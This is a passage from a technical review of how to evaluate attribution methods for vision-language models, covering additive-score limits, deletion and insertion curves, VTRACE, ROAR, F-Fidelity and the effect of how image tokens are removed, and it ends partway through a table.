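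Zhao and colleagues justify this rule with a simplified statistical model in which each token is a noisy measurement of one hidden source. In that model, every token carries the same amount of information on its own, so ranking tokens individually would produce a tie. Selections differ only in how much the information in their tokens overlaps.

With 10% of the tokens left, FP-Prune kept 84.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance and 82.4% of InternVL3.5-8B's, compared with 82.9% and 77.9% for DivPrune. The study did not test random or attention-based selection. FP-Prune also selects tokens without using the question, so we cannot tell from its success which tokens the model used for a particular answer.

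### The limits of one score per token

The two-token cases also show why no set of individual scores can fully describe a model whose inputs interact. An additive attribution gives each token one number and predicts the effect of a group by adding those numbers up. For the house number, let the scores be α and β. The predictions for a alone, b alone and both together should be 0, 0 and 1, so the total error is

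|α| + |β| + |1 − α − β|

This error is at least 1 for any scores. The same minimum applies to the duplicates, where all three predictions should be 1. Adding a score for the pair, counted only when both tokens are present, removes the error. The house number needs a score of 1 for the pair and 0 for each token, and the car needs 1 for each token and −1 for the pair.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves similar results for larger numbers of features. It defines the error as the gap between the true effect of adding or removing a set of features and the sum of the relevant scores, totaled over all possible sets. For certain functions that multiply features together, it derives a lower bound on the error of any scores for individual features. It also proves that scores for groups of features can bring the error to zero if the groups match the terms of the function. Finding the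 right groups is difficult because 576 tokens have 165,600 possible pairs, and larger groups add to that number.

You and colleagues calculated the lower bound for increasing numbers of features and found that it grew roughly exponentially. They did not prove this trend, and it is less serious than it sounds because the number of sets doubles with every added feature, so the total error can grow even while the typical error shrinks. For example, an output might depend on 100 features and disappear if any of them is missing. If every feature has a score of 0.02, the average error over all sets is only about 0.08, because most sets contain around 50 features and their scores add up to about 1. But the predicted drop from removing a single feature is 0.02, when the true drop is 1. Additive scores can therefore be accurate for most sets and still be very wrong for small ones.

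The best-known negative result about attribution, from Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns a different problem. It covers methods that are complete, as described earlier for Integrated Gradients, and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties, so the theorem applies to them. It does not cover attention scores. Under the theorem, if the class of models is flexible enough, a score with both properties cannot reliably show how the output responds when a feature changes slightly from its actual value. For any two such responses, there are models that respond in those two ways near the input but for which the feature gets the same score, so in the worst case a person who sees only the score can do no better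 than guess.

Two models with one input each show why. The input's baseline is 0 and its actual value is 1. As the input increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Both methods give the input a score of 1 in each model, although a small further increase in the input would raise the first model's output and might lower the second's.

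Neither this example nor the models in the proof have interacting features, so the theorem is not about features that duplicate each other or are needed together. It also doesn't show that complete and linear scores fail removal tests. In both models, replacing the input with its baseline lowers the output by exactly 1, which equals the score. In any model without interactions, completeness and linearity guarantee this match for every feature, provided that removal uses the same baseline as the attribution.

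Bilodeau and his coauthors also tested small networks trained on three image datasets. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler methods did little better than guessing at whether changing a pixel would raise the output or affect it much. The tests covered single pixels in small classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about image tokens in a vision-language model. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly, which can take a lot of computation. In their example, detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

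## What do deletion and insertion curves measure?

Deletion and insertion curves test a ranking of image tokens at many cutoffs, whereas a pruning or ablation result tests it at one, such as the top quarter. Researchers remove or restore tokens in ranked order and record the model's score for a fixed output after each step. Many papers summarize the curve as the area under it and use that number to decide which attribution method is most faithful.

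### Drawing the curves

A deletion curve shows how the output's score changes as the complete image's tokens are replaced with something uninformative, from highest-ranked to lowest, until nothing is left of the image. An insertion curve shows how the score changes as the tokens are restored to an empty image in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so a ranking counts as faithful if the area under the deletion curve is small and the area under the insertion curve is large.

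To make images comparable, researchers often rescale each curve so that the empty image scores 0 and the full image scores 1. If f_k is the score after step k, then

r_k = (f_k − f_empty) / (f_full − f_empty)

and with K equal steps the area is

(r_0/2 + r_1 + … + r_(K−1) + r_K/2) / K

Take an invented image of four tokens. Tokens a and b are duplicates that together or separately add 0.6 to the score, c adds 0.4, and d adds nothing. Here are the curves for two rankings:

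| Test and ranking | Start | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: a, c, b, d | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.775 |
| Insertion: c, a, b, d | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Deletion: a, c, b, d | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Deletion: c, a, b, d | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.425 |

The ranking that starts with a does better on insertion because a has the largest effect on its own. The ranking that starts with c does better on deletion because nothing else compensates when c is removed. Insertion tests sufficiency and deletion tests necessity, so the two can disagree even when neither is wrong.

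A random ranking is a useful baseline. Over all 24 orders of these four tokens, the insertion and deletion areas both average 0.625. They are equal because removing random tokens leaves a random set of tokens. If both tests use the same replacement, a random ranking should therefore have no gap between the two areas, apart from noise.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the ranking with the largest insertion area also gives the best set of every size, provided that each best set contains the next smaller one. In that case, a single area is enough to judge a ranking. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models. The deletion test in the example violates the equivalent condition, because c is the most damaging single token to remove but a and b are the most damaging pair.

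### VTRACE

VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, is among the most thorough applications of these curves to vision-language models. It uses three steps to attribute a response that contains written reasoning.

It begins with a matrix of direct contributions between tokens. At each layer, attention adds an update vector Δ_j to position j, built from vectors that earlier positions supply. VTRACE takes the vector that token i supplies and subtracts the average over all input tokens of the same kind, image or text. The remainder, g_i, is what distinguishes token i from the others. The direct contribution is

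W(i, j) = average over layers of [Σ over heads A(j, i) × (g_i · Δ_j)]⁺ / ‖Δ_j‖

where A(j, i) is the attention weight. The contribution is large if g_i points the same way as the update and j attends strongly to i. The plus sign again turns negative values into zero. The formula covers only attention and does not involve the probabilities of the output words, so W measures how tokens move one another's vectors and not how they change the answer.

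The next step adds up indirect contributions. If Ŵ is W divided by its largest entry, then

R = Ŵ + Ŵ² + Ŵ³ + … = (I − Ŵ)⁻¹ − I

Ŵ² covers every path with one token in between, Ŵ³ covers every path with two, and so on. The sum is finite because tokens contribute only to later tokens. As an invented example, suppose a patch contributes 0.01 directly to the answer, 0.5 to the generated word "badge" and 0.4 to "wearing", and these words contribute 0.5 and 0.6 to the answer. The total is 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.50, and the strongest single path, through "badge", accounts for half of it.

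This is how the officer's cap mentioned earlier rises from 164th to 2nd of 176 patches. Following only the strongest path gets it no higher than 51st. To get one score per token, VTRACE multiplies the token's total contribution to the response by one plus the total it received from earlier tokens. A patch therefore also gets credit for content that passes through it.

The last step puts image and text scores on a common scale. Without it, words tend to crowd out patches. When the model correctly counted two dogs in one photo, two existing methods had no image patches among their ten highest-ranked tokens. VTRACE replaces all image tokens, all prompt text, or both with padding, and records the resulting drops in the response's log-probability, D_I, D_T and D_both. It then computes a Shapley value for each kind of input:

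φ_I = ½ (D_I + D_both − D_T)

φ_T = ½ (D_T + D_both − D_I)

Drops of 2, 5 and 8 give 2.5 for the image and 5.5 for the text. If the raw scores add up to 1 for the image and 11 for the text, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 5, so that the totals become 5 and 11, the same ratio as 2.5 to 5.5.

### How VTRACE performed

Yuan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B write one response to each question in six visual reasoning benchmarks, which range from mathematics and college exams to logic puzzles. They kept the responses fixed and compared VTRACE with seven other methods: AttnLRP; attention rollout; FlashTrace and FlowTracer, which also follow influence through generated text; IFR, which traces influence layer by layer; HETA, which uses second-order gradients; and ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives.

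To remove image tokens, the team blurred the matching regions of the picture and encoded it again. It did this in up to 20 groups, so each curve took at most 21 runs. These are the plain averages of the six image-only results:

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.298 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.203 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.208 |
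| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.170 |
| IFR | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.189 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.167 |
| HETA | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.075 |
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.055 |

VTRACE had the best score on both tests in all six benchmarks. It led less consistently on other models. With InternVL3.5-8B on the logic puzzles, for example, attention rollout had an insertion area of 0.622 and VTRACE had 0.617.

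The team also removed parts of VTRACE to see what each contributes. In these tests, the full method averaged 0.631 for insertion and 0.327 for deletion, slightly different from the plain averages above. Removing the indirect paths gave 0.578 and 0.362, close to the figures for the best existing methods. Skipping the subtraction of the average vector gave 0.625 and 0.340. Most of VTRACE's advantage therefore comes from including the indirect paths.

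### What the score rewards

The score behind these curves is the average likelihood per token of the original response y:

f = exp( (1/n) Σ log p(y_t | image, prompt, earlier words of y) )

The model receives the earlier words of the original response at every step, even after the evidence for them has disappeared from the image. Suppose the response is "He is wearing a cap with a police badge, so he is an officer." Blurring the cap makes "cap" and "badge" less likely. But when the model predicts "officer", its input still includes the words "police badge", so "officer" may stay likely even though the badge is no longer visible.

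The curve therefore mostly measures which patches matter at the point where visual information first enters the text. It cannot show what the model would have written without the cap. This limits what the test can confirm about VTRACE's central idea, that patches influence the answer through the words in between. Blurring the cap changes the internal vectors at the word "badge", which can affect the score, but the word stays in place. A more direct test would blur the top-ranked patches, let the model write a new response, and check whether its answer changes.

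Many words in a response depend little on the image, which also dilutes the effect. If only 5 of a response's 100 tokens depend on the image and their probabilities fall from 0.9 to 0.1, f falls by only about 10%. Rescaling then hides how small the drop was. The curve runs from 1 to 0 whether blurring the whole image lowers f from 0.80 to 0.76 or to 0.10, and both responses count equally in the average. The area therefore measures how early the drop comes, not how much the model relies on the image.

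Yuan and colleagues also keep deletion curves from rising and insertion curves from falling. If a deletion curve falls to 0.4 and then recovers to 0.9, they record the later value as 0.4. For a curve of 1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0, this cuts the area from 0.60 to 0.43. The same rule raises insertion areas, so even a random ranking would show a gap between insertion and deletion areas. The study did not test a random ranking to measure that gap, so ReAGent's gap of 0.055 might be no better than chance. VTRACE's gap is more than five times as large on the same responses, so its ranking contains information about what the model uses.

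Another concern is that VTRACE scales image scores against text scores by masking inputs and measuring the drop in likelihood, which is nearly the same procedure used in the test. For text, the masking is identical, since both use the padding token. This overlap cannot explain the image-only results, because multiplying every image score by the same number leaves the order of the patches unchanged. The image-only areas were the same with and without rescaling.

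When image and text were ranked together, rescaling raised VTRACE's insertion area from 0.602 to 0.610 and lowered its deletion area from 0.200 to 0.187. Taking the best existing method on each benchmark and test gives averages of about 0.573 for insertion and 0.222 for deletion. So VTRACE would probably still lead without rescaling, though by less on deletion.

A method can go further and optimize the curves directly. Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce rankings with good areas under the insertion and deletion curves for four image classifiers. The network's average gap between the two areas was 0.494, the highest of the nine methods they compared, although it ranked fifth on one classifier. They argue that this approach is principled if one accepts the curves as a definition of faithfulness. Otherwise, a high score from such a method is weak evidence that its rankings are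 faithful, as it is for EAGLE.

### Stopping at 5, 15 and 30%

Individual points on the curve provide details that are lost in the area under it. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the score after removing or restoring 5, 15 and 30% of an image's pixels, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The paper's own method adds up what each image token contributes directly to an output word's logit through attention, and ignores indirect routes.

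The score is the log-likelihood of the model's original output, scaled so that a blank image gives 0 and the full image gives 100. The table shows results for captions of everyday photos. TAM is the activation-map method mentioned earlier.

| Method | Deletion, 5% | 15% | 30% | Insertion, 5% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1's method | 71.0 | 59.5 | 50.3 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 45.2 |
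| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 64.2 | 52.9 | −0.1 | 12.1 | 45.7 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 71.6 | 58.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| Raw attention | 84.4 | 78.9 | 73.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 16.0 |

Saliency-R1's method is the best at every deletion point. TAM is clearly the best at 15% insertion, even though removing its top 15% does less damage than removing attention rollout's top 15%. By 30% insertion, three methods are tied. The area under the whole curve would combine these results into one number.

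The insertion scores at 5% are close to zero for every method, so they barely help to determine which ranking is better. On a second dataset, which tests descriptions of how objects relate to each other, all the 5% insertion scores were negative, from −2.7 for Saliency-R1's method to −11.8 for AttnLRP. Showing the pixels ranked most important made the original output less likely than showing a blank image did. A few patches on a blank background are an unusual input, and the model may misread them. Yuan and colleagues' procedure would hide such a result, because its insertion curve starts at 0 and can only rise.

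Like VTRACE's evaluation, this one scores a fixed output while the model can see the output's earlier words. This matters less for a short caption than for a long chain of reasoning, but "wave" is still easier to predict once the caption has mentioned a "surfer".

### Do the metrics agree?

If deletion and insertion measured the same quality, they should rank attribution methods in roughly the same order. The Spearman rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

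In the VTRACE results, the insertion and deletion rankings of the eight methods have a correlation of 0.90, using the averages in the table above. The rankings differ mainly on attention rollout, which is fourth on insertion and sixth on deletion. The correlation is much lower in the caption results for Saliency-R1, where it is 0.14 at 15% of pixels and 0.66 at 30% for the five methods in the table plus Grad-CAM. These figures are rough because there are so few methods, but they suggest that agreement depends on how much of the curve is included.

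*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) is an early and influential study of this problem. It tested four attribution methods on a small image classifier and compared them with an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using the model. Up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels were removed, starting either from the most relevant, which is the deletion test, or from the least relevant. The second order produces the same images as the end of an insertion curve, in reverse, as *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) also describes for text.

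The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. When the team replaced pixels with the dataset's average color, gradient times input was the best on the first test and the worst on the second. The edge detector was among the best on the second. The detector gives low scores to areas of uniform color, and overwriting those areas removes little that the classifier needs. A ranking can therefore do well on this part of the insertion curve without reflecting anything about the model.

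Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the two scores across 10,000 images for each method. The correlations ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP, and the team interprets the variation as a sign that the metrics don't measure the same thing. But if they used the raw scores, agreement would produce a negative correlation, because a large drop is good when the most relevant pixels go first and bad when the least relevant go first. The positive correlations, even the high ones, may only mean that some images are easy to disrupt whichever pixels one removes. A third metric, which correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of removing that pixel alone, had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 with the deletion test.

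Even a single metric ranked the methods differently on different images. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same order and 0 if the orders agree no more than by chance. The highest value was 0.48, and values below 0.65 are usually considered unreliable, so the method with the best average may not give the best explanation of a particular image. The researchers tested only one small classifier, and they stress that their results can show only that such metrics are sometimes unreliable.

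Later studies find similar conflicts in newer models. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested attribution methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, and included the random control that many studies omit. As expected, random orders had nearly equal areas for deletion (0.512) and insertion (0.505). Grad-SAM clearly beat chance on deletion, with an area of 0.412, but its insertion area was 0.525, with a confidence interval that overlapped heavily with that of the random orders. A researcher who ran only the deletion test would therefore call Grad-SAM's ranking informative, even though it was not clearly better than chance on insertion.

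Part of the conflict comes from the shape of the attribution map. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports that insertion tends to favor broad maps, and therefore doesn't use it as the only criterion for ranking methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a problem with dense maps. They give many words similar scores, so slight noise can reorder those words and change the curve, even if the overall distribution of importance is reasonable.

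A metric can rank methods consistently and still be wrong. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that insertion ranked methods more consistently than deletion when they varied the replacement for missing pixels. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the classifier had trained on. The researchers suspect that insertion mainly rewards whichever method makes the images resemble the training data soonest.

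The most favorable evidence on agreement comes from *DocXEval*, by Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026). They applied 13 attribution methods and 17 metrics to four document-processing models and found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness metrics, but judged two others unreliable. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how the output changes, was the best method overall.

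That result may partly reflect a shared procedure, since many faithfulness metrics also hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) acknowledges this problem for one of its metrics, which uses the same occlusion step as the explanations it evaluates. When several metrics remove information in similar ways, their agreement is weak evidence that the winning method found what the model uses.

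## Does the way a token is removed change the verdict?

Two studies can remove the same tokens and get different results, because removing a token can mean deleting it, overwriting it or altering the picture. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed the same random words from the inputs to text classifiers in five ways. In one classifier, replacing the words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with a special mask token.

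### What each kind of removal does

| Method | Position numbers | Size of the vector | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and renumber | later tokens move up | no vector left | remaining weights grow |
| Delete, keep numbering | unchanged, with gaps | no vector left | remaining weights grow |
| Zeros | unchanged | zero | usually still takes a share |
| Average image vector | unchanged | usually shorter than normal | takes a share and adds generic content |
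| Padding token | unchanged | may differ from image tokens | takes a share unless masked |
| Token from another image | unchanged | normal | takes a share and adds unrelated content |
| Blurred or black pixels | unchanged | set by the encoder | other image tokens change too |

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on attention. One attention head draws on three tokens, a, b and c. Their exponentiated scores are 5, 3 and 2, and softmax divides these by their total of 10 to give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Per unit of weight, b adds 2 to the output and c adds 1, while a is an attention sink that adds nothing.

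| Treatment of token a | Weight at a's position | Weight on b | Weight on c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Deleted | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Replaced with zeros | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Replaced with an average vector | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.43 |

Deleting a token with weight w divides every other weight by 1 − w, so here the other two weights double. The output doubles too, even though token a held no visual evidence. The row for zeros assumes a layer without bias terms, where a zero vector gets a score of 0. Softmax exponentiates that score to 1, so the zeroed token still gets a sixth of the attention. The last row assumes that the average vector has an exponentiated score of 2 and adds 1 to the output per unit of weight.

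Deleting a single image token usually raises the attention weights of the others too little to matter. If the token held 0.2% of the attention, the other weights grow by about 0.2%. But pruning deletes hundreds of tokens at once, and if together they held 30% of the attention, the remaining weights grow by 43%.

A zeroed token also doesn't stay at zero. In a layer without bias terms, a zero vector produces a zero query, which attends equally to every earlier position. After the first layer, the token's position therefore holds a blend of everything before it, which later layers can use.

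An average vector is usually shorter than the vectors that went into it, because they point in different directions. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. Many language models normalize vectors before computing attention, so this difference in length doesn't affect the attention scores, but later updates still change a short vector proportionally more than a long one. Models usually ignore padding tokens during training, so they may never have learned to treat a padding vector as empty. A token from another photo has a realistic length, but it could add unrelated content, such as a dog's ear in a picture of a kitchen.

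Blurring may leave some of the evidence in place. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) could still roughly tell what some photos showed after blurring them completely. If a model can do the same, a deletion curve that uses blur, like the one for VTRACE, will understate how much the model relies on a region.

Renumbering causes trouble when the task depends on location. In LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid, tokens 100 and 500 lie in the 5th and 21st rows. If a pruning method keeps only tokens 0, 100 and 500 and renumbers them 0, 1 and 2, the language model receives them as neighbors. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) blames this mismatch for lost accuracy in locating objects, and reports that keeping the original numbers improves performance at no extra computational cost. *VPRune* (2026) does the same. It gives each kept token the position

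p = (number of tokens before the image) + (the token's original place in the image)

and starts the question where it would have started without pruning. The sequence is still short, and only the numbering has gaps. Where a pruning study renumbered its tokens, some of the heavy losses on object-location tasks may come from the renumbering and not from missing tokens.

### Missing evidence or an unfamiliar input?

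Removing a token may change the output because the model has lost evidence, or because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. A removal test is meant to measure only the loss of evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that accuracy can fall sharply because the altered images are unfamiliar to the model. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average color. The accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 76.68% on clean photos to 0.5%. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on photos damaged in this way, it scored 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels were therefore enough to classify most of the photos, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. The 63-point gap is only a rough measure of unfamiliarity,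 since the new network may use cues that the original one ignored.

Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), applies this idea to attribution methods. For each method, they rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average color, train five new networks on the result and measure their accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly even after retraining.

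Retraining the model reversed the conclusion about several popular methods. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to find important pixels before retraining, because removing the top-ranked ones made accuracy collapse. After retraining, all three did no better than a random ranking and often did worse. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random.

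### Does retraining still test the same model?

ROAR retrains the model after removing inputs, so it scores different models from the one the attributions were meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR is therefore more a test of whether a method finds a dataset's key features than of whether it explains the original model. Suppose a model reads a car's color from one patch and ignores a second patch that shows the same color. A ranking that puts the first patch on top is faithful, but if researchers remove that patch and retrain, the new model can learn to use the second one and lose no accuracy.

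Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model, but reply that if accuracy drops afterwards, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels were either uninformative or redundant. Testing several removal levels should reveal redundancy, because accuracy would fall suddenly once the last copy of the information was removed.

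An artificial dataset from Hooker and colleagues suggests that the objection is stronger than this reply allows. Only 4 of its 16 features carry information about the label, but all 16 share a common source of noise. The researchers tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Removing features in that order quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues present this as a failure of the test without retraining. But a least-squares model fitted to such data puts weight on the 12 features, because it can use them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on them, while ROAR correctly showed that they carry no information about the label.

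*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method always removes the bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a network that learns to recognize the hole keeps its accuracy. The test could therefore penalize better rankings more.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring an attribution map before choosing the pixels to remove improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The blur uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. They conclude that ROAR favors smooth maps. That is probably right, but the blurring result alone doesn't settle it, because averaging neighboring scores can also cancel noise and so improve the ranking even though it loses information.

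### Training with gaps from the start

Hase and colleagues disagree with Hooker and colleagues about what the problem is. They argue that when someone replaces part of the input to a single trained model and the output changes, the replacement is clearly the cause. They worry instead that a model's response to unfamiliar input depends on accidents such as the random seed. They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To explain one of its predictions, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token and compares the outputs. The classifier never saw a mask token in training, so its output for that token reflects nothing it learned from data.

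Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. They add a copy of each training example that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of replacement made almost no difference. For models without it, they recommend using the mask token or blocking all attention to the removed words, the two methods that did the least damage.

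The extra training can also change which attribution method scores better. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the team measured how much confidence a model lost when it kept only the words a method had chosen, so a smaller loss is better. With ordinary models, the loss was 11.9 points for Anchors, which looks for words that almost always determine the prediction, and 20.0 for LIME, which fits a linear model to predictions on altered texts. With the specially trained models, it was 31.0 for Anchors and 27.1 for LIME. Some of this reversal may reflect a real difference between the two sets of models, which could rely on different words.

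Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine training of this kind with a limit on how much the test removes. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of up to β missing. To test the s top-ranked of N features, they then remove a random fraction of those s features, equal to

min(α, βN / s)

where α is the fraction they would otherwise use. With 576 tokens, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and the top 144 tokens under test, the limit is 0.4, so the test removes 57 tokens. It never removes more than the model met in fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning doesn't use any attribution map, one copy serves for all methods and the holes can't reveal the answer.

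To check the measure itself, the team replaced more and more of an existing method's ranking with noise, which gave six rankings in a known order of quality. The table shows how well each test recovered that order for ResNet classifiers when the test removed top-ranked pixels. I set the signs so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. "Partial removal" removes a random part of the top-ranked pixels without any fine-tuning.

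| Original ranking and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR put the noisiest rankings near the top. Partial removal matched F-Fidelity in the other three rows. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing less, and fine-tuning helped in one difficult case. The check assumes that noise always makes a ranking worse, which is true only if the original ranking was good. When the researchers kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, all four tests recovered the order perfectly.

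F-Fidelity still evaluates a fine-tuned copy, so a weaker form of the objection to ROAR applies. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the objection by fine-tuning the model that people will actually use. Its version of the language model RoBERTa learned to handle masked words with no loss of performance on 16 datasets, so researchers can test that same model by masking. This doesn't help explain a vision-language model that is already in use and had no such training.

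In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) freeze the original model and train only a linear correction to its outputs. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced the distortion from unfamiliar inputs about as well as methods that need more compute, and sometimes better. If the same holds for vision-language models, a linear correction could remove much of this distortion without retraining the model.

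### Dropping patches in vision transformers

Jain and colleagues found that some networks hardly need any of these remedies. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photos, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping the matching tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The remaining tokens kept their original position information.

As patches of the image were blacked out, ResNet-50 began to predict mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, apparently because it treated the pattern of black squares as part of the picture. The researchers call this kind of error missingness bias. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least noticeable patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the image was gone they had little to do with the photo. ViT-S often kept its original prediction or gave a related one.

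This difference determined whether a removal test could tell a real explanation from a random one. The team removed top-ranked patches according to four rankings: LIME rankings for the network under test, for a copy trained with another random seed, and for the other architecture, plus a random ranking. In ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate, so the test failed. In ViT-S, removing patches by the network's own ranking changed predictions the most, and removing them at random changed them little. Retraining on images with half the patches missing made the test work for ResNet-50 but barely changed its results for ViT-S, so the team considers retraining unnecessary for vision transformers.

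Dropping tokens explains only part of ViT-S's advantage over ResNet-50. ViT-S was much steadier even when the researchers blacked out patches instead of dropping them, although dropping them worked better. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) overstates the benefit by claiming that transformers can discard tokens without any missingness bias.

The result applies only partly to vision-language models. Jain and colleagues dropped patches before any attention took place, so no other token contained information from them. Most pruning and ablation tests remove tokens after the vision encoder, when other tokens may already contain some of that information. The remaining tokens then go to a language model trained on complete images.

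### Evidence from vision-language models

Deletion and insertion curves both include a score for an empty image, which depends on how the model behaves without visual information. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an early model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 4,500 questions about photos. The team replaced each photo with a written description, then used an image generator to turn that description back into a picture.

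| Input with the question | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 88.29% | 0.088 |
| Written description | 72.30% | 0.254 |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.36% | 0.149 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The generator worked only from the description, so its picture added no information about the original photo, yet the picture recovered 12 of the 16 lost points. Most of the loss therefore came from the lack of an image rather than from missing information, although the model may also be better at reading pictures than descriptions. If removing all the image tokens does this much harm by itself, the score for an empty image is an unreliable zero point for rescaled curves and Shapley values.

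*DCP-Prune* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that heavy pruning gives the model unfamiliar input. It compares the spread of the kept token vectors with that of the full set. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mismatch grew and accuracy fell as fewer tokens were kept. The paper concludes that the mismatch lowers accuracy. But keeping fewer tokens also removes more evidence, so accuracy would fall as the mismatch grew even if the mismatch were harmless.

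Their pruning method is designed to limit the shift. With 16 of 576 tokens, it kept 92.1% of performance, compared with 89.4% for the next best method. This result doesn't separate the causes either, because the method also blends content from discarded tokens into the ones it keeps. A cleaner test would hold the evidence fixed and vary only the mismatch.

### The case for removing only a little

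If large removals create unfamiliar inputs, researchers could look only at small ones. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, make this case with a first-order approximation. For a small change δ to an image I, the log-probability s of a chosen word changes by roughly

s(I + δ) − s(I) ≈ ∇s(I) · δ

so the test measures how the model responds near the real image, before large masks and saturation take over. The team removed or restored the top 10, 20 and 30% of pixels and recorded the change in log-probability for object words in captions. Their method, ERCR, averages attribution maps from three resized copies of the image and subtracts patterns that the map shares with those of earlier words. The table compares it with TAM, the activation-map method. Each cell gives ERCR's result first and TAM's second,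 and higher is better throughout.

| Model | Test | 10% of pixels | 20% of pixels | 30% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
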